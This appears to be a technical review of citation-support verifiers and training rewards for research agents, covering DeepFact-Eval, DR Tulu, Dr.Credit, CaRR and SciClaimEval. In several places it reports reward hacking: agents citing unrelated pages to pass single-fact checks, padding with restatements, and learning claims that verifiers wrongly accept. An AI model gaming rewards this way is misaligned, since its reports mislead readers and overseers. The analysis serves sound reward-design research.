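These scores may overstate the verifier's accuracy. The specialists first labeled the claims alone. They then reviewed verdicts and arguments from three AI agents, one after another, and revised their labels when an agent had better evidence. Their accuracy on the hidden test items rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. But the second and third agents were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so its arguments helped shape the labels later used to score it. The paper acknowledges that repeated revisions can tune a benchmark to the agents involved and proposes regular expert reviews.

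DeepFact-Eval also measures something different from a citation check. A true claim passes even if its citation is useless, so the reader may still be unable to verify it from the report. A sound conclusion that nobody has published may fail unless the verifier finds the premises and combines them itself. If the verifier finds too little evidence, it returns "inconclusive", which counts as unsupported. The paper acknowledges that its verifiers can't test claims that the literature doesn't address.

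Cost limits how often developers can use this method. At $1.16 per claim, a report with 100 claims costs $116 to check. Checking related claims in groups of ten cuts this to $21 but lowers accuracy to 76.3%.

### What human annotators agree on

Hirsch and colleagues give their annotators guidelines for sentences that draw on several pieces of information. Annotators see a sentence from the report and everything its writer received, including a plan, notes from several research agents and a list of sources. They choose one of six labels:

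- The sentence needs no citation.
- The writer's information doesn't fully support it.
- The information supports it, but a necessary part has no citation.
- The necessary information has citations, but the sentence has none.
- The sentence has citations, but they don't cover all the necessary information.
- The sentence is correct.

If the writer received A and B with their citations, the deduction is correct when it cites both and insufficiently cited when it cites only A. Pair counting instead gives the deduction a higher score when it leaves out the citation for a premise. The labels also distinguish a false claim from a sound one with poor citations.

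Two annotators labeled each of 50 sentences. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.71. A third person settled the disagreements, and the automated method matched the final label for 76% of the sentences.

The 0.71 agreement figure doesn't show how often people agree that a particular inference follows from its sources, because it covers all kinds of sentences and the guidelines don't define how much inference "support" allows. Two annotators could agree on every restatement and still disagree about the closure and the shortage. The figures from TROVE and *ReportLogic* don't measure agreement on particular inferences either, because annotators there labeled kinds of links or compared whole reports.

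## Joint support as a training reward

After developers decide how much inference to accept, they still have to convert the verifier's verdicts into a numerical reward for training. In several recent rewards for research agents, the verifier checks a claim against all of its sources together. But these rewards use the joint verdict differently, so the pump deduction can earn a full score under one and zero under another.

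### Pooling every source

In the DR Tulu recipe, the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rates all of a claim's snippets together for support and relevance, so it never rates A or B alone. If it accepts the deduction that the company made no X200 pumps in April 2025, that claim scores 1, the same as a restatement.

Shao and colleagues then combine the average claim score with a score for valid references:

citation reward = 0.6 × average claim score + 0.4 × share of cited IDs that match a retrieved snippet

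The deduction's score depends on the judge as well as the formula. *DEEPRUBRIC* uses the same weights, but its judge checks for nearly identical wording, so the deduction could easily score lower there.

Pooling also does not penalize extra citations. If the agent adds E, the report of a shortage in July, to the deduction's citations, the combined text still supports the deduction and is relevant to it. Huang and colleagues avoid this by removing each citation in turn to see whether the claim needs it.

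Averaging can also discourage sound deductions, because a new claim raises the average only if its own expected score is higher than that average. If an agent's other claims average 0.95 and the judge accepts 80% of its sound deductions, each deduction lowers the expected reward. Huang and colleagues instead give a sentence a fixed reward if its cited passages together entail it and an equal penalty if they don't. Each citation likewise earns or loses a fixed amount. If a developer adds these up, any claim that the verifier is more likely to accept than reject is worth making. But every extra restatement also adds to the total, so training could favor padding.

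The DR Tulu team used its citation reward for about a third of the training run. They turned it off after 650 of the 4,000 steps because it was no longer improving performance and its many judge calls slowed training. They turned it back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000 because citation performance had dropped.

That drop is a reason for caution about the project's test of the reward, which split training into two branches at step 650 and ran both to step 1,300. The branches performed comparably. Averaged over four benchmarks, the branch with the citation reward scored 60.6 and the one without it 61.2. On the scientific benchmark SQAv2, which includes citation precision and recall, they scored 86.4 and 86.7. But both branches had already trained with the reward for 650 steps, and the later drop suggests that 650 steps without it may be too few to show its effect. The test therefore doesn't show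 how an agent would cite if it had never received the reward.

Over the full course of reinforcement learning, citation precision on SQAv2 rose from 65.3% to 90.5% and recall from 51.6% to 71.6%. The rubric reward was active throughout, so the citation reward may account for only part of the improvement.

A sample report in the paper suggests that an agent may not cite sources jointly even when the reward allows it. The report concludes that a harmful gain of function is the most consistent explanation for the effects of a variant of CACNA1A, a calcium channel gene. One reason is that a database classifies the variant as a cause of a hereditary migraine, and another is that this migraine is associated with gain-of-function variants. The conclusion has no citation tag. The tags after it restate the premises, and each names a single snippet.

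A reader can easily follow this argument. But if the claim extractor relies on the tags, the judge checks only whether the uncited conclusion needs a citation, not whether the two snippets together support it. One report can't show how common this is, and the agent may have learned to write this way from the example answers it was trained on before reinforcement learning.

### A joint score multiplied by single-source scores

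The reward in *Dr.Credit*, which appeared in September 2026, does discourage extra citations, but it does so by bringing back the single-source check. The total reward for a report is:

total = 0.70 × rubrics + 0.15 × citations + 0.05 × format + 0.05 × searches + 0.05 × length

The citation part is again a weighted sum:

citations = 0.4 × share of references that resolve to retrieved evidence + 0.6 × semantic support

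Semantic support is an average over the report's cited claims. For each claim, let J be the support from all its sources together and I the fraction of its sources that support it individually. The claim's score is their harmonic mean:

score = 2JI / (J + I)

A harmonic mean is 0 whenever either number is 0. For the deduction, J can be as high as 1, but neither A nor B supports the claim alone, so I = 0/2 and the score is 0. A more capable verifier wouldn't raise the score, because 0/2 is the correct value of I.

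The verifier may well give the deduction a low J too. Its prompt tells it to split the claim into factual propositions and look for direct support for each. An equivalent paraphrase counts, but "a plausible inference does not". When there are several sources, the verifier judges their "joint coverage", and any one of them may support a given proposition. This is union coverage, which the deduction lacks. The verifier might still rate the joint support as full because the deduction follows from A and B and so is more than plausible, but the claim would score 0 either way.

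The conjunction is harder to score because the paper doesn't state whether a source that partially supports a claim counts as "individually supporting". The prompt gives a similar example, a claim that a company launched in 2024 and raised $10 million, with a separate source for each half. The two sources together get 2 points out of 2, and the first source alone gets 1, for partial support. If partial support doesn't count, the conjunction scores 0. If it counts as half, I is 0.5 and the score is 0.67. If it counts fully, the score is 1.

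The next table compares the two rewards for several claims. M is a magazine article stating that the company made no X200 pumps in April. The table assumes that both verifiers accept every claim that follows from its sources taken together.

| Claim | Citations | Shao and colleagues | *Dr.Credit* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement of the closure | B | 1 | 1 |
| Restatement of the closure | B, E | 1 | 0.67 |
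| Conjunction | A, B | 1 | 0, 0.67 or 1 |
| Deduction | A, B | 1 | 0 |
| Deduction | A, B, M | 1 | 0.5 |
| Deduction | M | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, the harmonic mean usefully penalizes citing E, which contributes nothing to a claim about the closure. The last three rows show a side effect, which is that an agent that has found M gets the highest reward by citing M alone, even though a careful reader would want to see the evidence in A and B.

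The weights keep the penalty small. In a report with 20 cited claims, scoring 0 instead of 1 on one claim lowers the reward by 0.15 × 0.6 / 20 = 0.0045. Meeting one of ten equally weighted rubrics adds 0.70 / 10 = 0.07, more than 15 times as much. The rubric judge uses a scale from 0 to 4, and a single step on that scale adds 0.0175, more than enough to offset three claims that score 0. By the break-even formula, synthesis is therefore worthwhile if it earns any noticeable rubric credit.

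The agent may also be able to avoid the loss by leaving the citations off. The verifier's prompt takes a cited claim as input, and the paper describes no penalty for a claim without a citation. However, the agent's instructions require a citation for every nontrivial factual claim.

Other parts of the training can reward premises. The agent earns credit for each web page it visits, based on how much new support the page adds for each rubric. A page that adds nothing for a rubric earns 0, a partial clue earns 0.2 and a valuable one earns 0.5. For rubrics that call for reasoning, the instructions allow credit for a useful premise. For a rubric on whether the company could have made X200 pumps in April, the agent could earn credit for reading the page with B. But if it cited that page for its conclusion, the page would count as unsupportive in the citation score.

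No experiment in *Dr.Credit* removes the citation term. The ablations (tests that remove one component at a time) vary how the agent earns credit for searches and page visits, drop the record of earlier evidence, or train the research steps with only one of the two kinds of reward. Every ablation still trains the final report on the full outcome reward, and the GRPO baseline also uses that full reward, so the published comparisons can't show whether the citation term made the agent cite better, synthesize less or do neither.

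Some indirect evidence points against a large effect. On validation rubrics that call for reasoning, the agent scored 75.3 out of 100 before reinforcement learning, 84.0 after GRPO with this outcome reward, and 90.0 when training also gave credit for searches and page visits. With the same search tools, DR Tulu-8B scored 83.3 and the agent from *DEEPRUBRIC* scored 85.6. These two agents share a base model with the GRPO agent that scored 84.0, and their scores are within about 2 points of its score, even though the three citation rewards could treat the deduction very differently. But the agents also differ in training data and rubrics. The judge also reads the report without its sources, so these scores don't show whether the conclusions follow from the cited pages.

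### Checking that the facts connect

*Chaining the Evidence*, from January 2026, describes a reward that checks whether supported facts fit together. The reward, Citation-aware Rubric Rewards (CaRR), is for search agents that give short answers to long, puzzle-like questions. One question starts with an organization that raises money for three health bodies, then passes through a hospital, a city, a bus depot and a highway. It ends by asking who took over a scenic road in the early 1970s.

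An agent trained only on the correctness of its final answers got this right after 21 rounds of searching and reading, but it skipped most of the chain and guessed in its notes that the city might be Ottawa. An agent trained with CaRR took 41 rounds, identified the city as Kingston and cited sources for each step.

Before training, a language model breaks each question into statements of one fact each, with placeholders for the names that the agent has to find. One such statement is "E4 educated a male activist, E6". CaRR then scores an answer in three steps:

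1. **Entity identification.** A judge model finds the name that the answer gives for each placeholder. A statement stays in the running only if the answer names everything in it.
2. **Citation-based rubric judgment.** A program pools the retrieved text from up to 20 pages cited anywhere in the answer. The judge fills in the names and decides whether the pooled text fully supports each statement.
3. **Evidence connectivity check.** A program builds a graph that links each supported statement to the names in it. Starting from the final answer, it follows the links and counts the statements it can reach.

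The rubric reward is the number of statements reached divided by the number in the question.

CaRR doesn't penalize a fact for drawing on several pages, because its second step pools them. The third step goes beyond a joint check of each fact. The table shows how changing parts of the method affected average accuracy over four search benchmarks for a model with 4 billion parameters.

| Training | Average accuracy |
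|---|---|
| Reward for correct final answers only | 28.7% |
| CaRR added | 36.6% |
| CaRR without entity identification | 34.3% |
| CaRR without the connectivity check | 31.9% |
| CaRR also applied to wrong answers | 27.1% |

Without the connectivity check, more than half of the improvement disappeared. According to the paper, the agent learned to find names that fit one statement but were unrelated to the answer. For example, it could satisfy a statement about a city with a stone-built center by citing a page about any such city. An agent in training can exploit a check that tests facts one at a time, because facts that pass it don't necessarily form an argument.

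Connection is still weaker than entailment. "The Lund plant makes all of the company's X200 pumps" and "The Lund plant's output rose 25%" both mention Lund, so the graph links them, but they don't show that output of X200 pumps rose 25%. CaRR can tolerate this weakness because training also compares the final answer with one known to be correct.

The method depends on a known chain of facts because of how its training questions are made. A program makes each question by taking a random walk through a database of linked facts and disguising the names it passes. The question therefore contains every fact on the route, and a language model can list them without solving it. But someone who asks whether the company could have shipped X200 pumps made in April doesn't mention Lund or its closure. The researcher has to discover that those facts matter. A developer who listed them in advance would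 also penalize a report that supported the same conclusion with the company's production records.

Training also needs the correct final answer. In the last row of the table, where wrong answers could also earn the rubric reward, accuracy fell below that of the agent trained without CaRR. GenProve's reward has a similar limitation because it depends on a reference answer.

*Chaining the Evidence* acknowledges that its reward may not transfer directly to training on open-ended questions, but argues that synthetic questions are a good substitute. There is some support for this in the report-writing tasks of DeepResearch Bench, where a larger agent with 30 billion parameters scored 42.0 after training with CaRR and 39.3 after training on final answers alone. The biggest difference was in insight (35.9 compared with 31.7). Practice at building complete chains may therefore help an agent analyze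 evidence in reports, although these scores measure the quality of writing and analysis, not whether the citations support the conclusions.

The judge seems reliable on this material. In ten of the larger agent's attempts, it agreed with a human reviewer on 97.7% of 128 names and 95.1% of 164 decisions about support. But those decisions concerned single facts, and the paper doesn't separate false rejections from false acceptances.

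### Testing a joint verifier before training

Before a developer uses a joint verifier as a reward, it's worth testing whether it can distinguish sound combinations from unsound ones. A suitable test varies the sources but not the claim. In the table below, N is a notice that another of the company's plants, in Malmö, stayed closed from March to June 2025.

| Test item | Claim | Sources | Correct verdict |
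|---|---|---|---|
| Sound combination | The company made no X200 pumps in April 2025. | A, B | Supported |
| Premise removed | The company made no X200 pumps in April 2025. | A | Not supported |
| Source swapped | The company made no X200 pumps in April 2025. | A, N | Not supported |
| Matched restatement | The Lund plant stayed closed from March to June 2025. | A, B | Supported |
| Restatement, source swapped | The Lund plant stayed closed from March to June 2025. | A, N | Not supported |

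The swap is needed as well as the removed premise, because a verifier could do well on the removal item merely by accepting claims that come with two relevant sources. The swap rules this out because N is about as long as B and covers the same kind of event. If the verifier still accepts the claim, it probably failed to detect that the closed plant is the wrong one.

The restatements serve as a baseline, to separate trouble with combining from general strictness or difficulty with long inputs.

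The full test should repeat this pattern with aggregations, longer deductions and qualified causal claims. Its pages should be as long as the ones the agent will cite. People have to check the labels, and they need to agree on a standard for causal claims before checking those.

The results should list false rejections and false acceptances separately for each kind of claim, since verifiers with opposite faults can have the same overall accuracy. Suppose one verifier accepts 50% of sound combinations and 2% of damaged ones, while another accepts 95% and 47%. With equal numbers of sound and damaged combinations, both are right 74% of the time. If both also accept nearly all restatements, the first would push an agent strongly toward restating. The second would hardly discourage synthesis, but it would reward almost half of the agent's unsound conclusions.

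With 200 items of each kind, a 15-point difference between restatements and combinations would be clear, but a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

### Why the verifier shouldn't see both versions

*Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much giving a verifier the sound and damaged versions of an item together can inflate its score. The task used real claims from 180 scientific papers, along with the table or figure that supported each one. Annotators edited the evidence so that it no longer supported the claim, for example by changing a number in a table or swapping the labels in a chart. Because they edited the evidence instead of the claim, the claim's wording couldn't give the answer away.

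In the main task, systems had to decide whether a given version supported the claim. The ranking used pair accuracy, which counts a claim as correct only if the system judges both versions correctly. The two best systems reached 98.1%, but all six top-ranked systems used the pairing, typically by giving the two versions opposite labels. The best system that judged each version alone reached 73.8%. When the two leading teams worked without the pairing on the development data, their pair accuracy fell from 95.7% to 74.4% and from 94.3% to 82.7%.

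Part of the 24.3-point gap comes from using pair accuracy as the measure. A system that always gives the two versions opposite labels gets both right or both wrong, so its pair accuracy is about the same as its ordinary accuracy. A system that judges them separately has two chances to make a mistake. The best separate system had an ordinary accuracy of 86.5%, so if its errors were independent, its pair accuracy would be 0.865² = 74.8%, close to the actual 73.8%. A team that used the pairing scored 85.9% on both measures. In ordinary accuracy, the best separate system was 11.5 points behind the leader. One of the two leading teams also had people review some of its answers, so its score was not due to a model alone.

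A verifier has an easier task when it is told that exactly one of two versions is correct, because it only has to pick the version that fits better, without judging how much support is enough. In training, it has to make that judgment from one claim and one set of sources. A developer should therefore present each test item in a separate call, without revealing that a counterpart exists, and use the same cut-off score as in training. The developer can still calculate pair accuracy afterward to measure how often the verifier accepts a claim when both premises are present and rejects it when one is missing.

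SciClaimEval can't indicate how well verifiers combine sources, since each claim has only one table or figure as evidence.

The developer should also put the test items through the whole reward formula, because the formula in *Dr.Credit* would score the deduction 0 even if the verifier got every joint verdict right. It makes sense to repeat the test during training with claims from the agent's latest reports, because an agent can learn to write the kinds of claims that a verifier wrongly accepts. Shao and colleagues found that when they skipped the stage of learning from example answers, the agent earned more reward in training but did much worse on other benchmarks.
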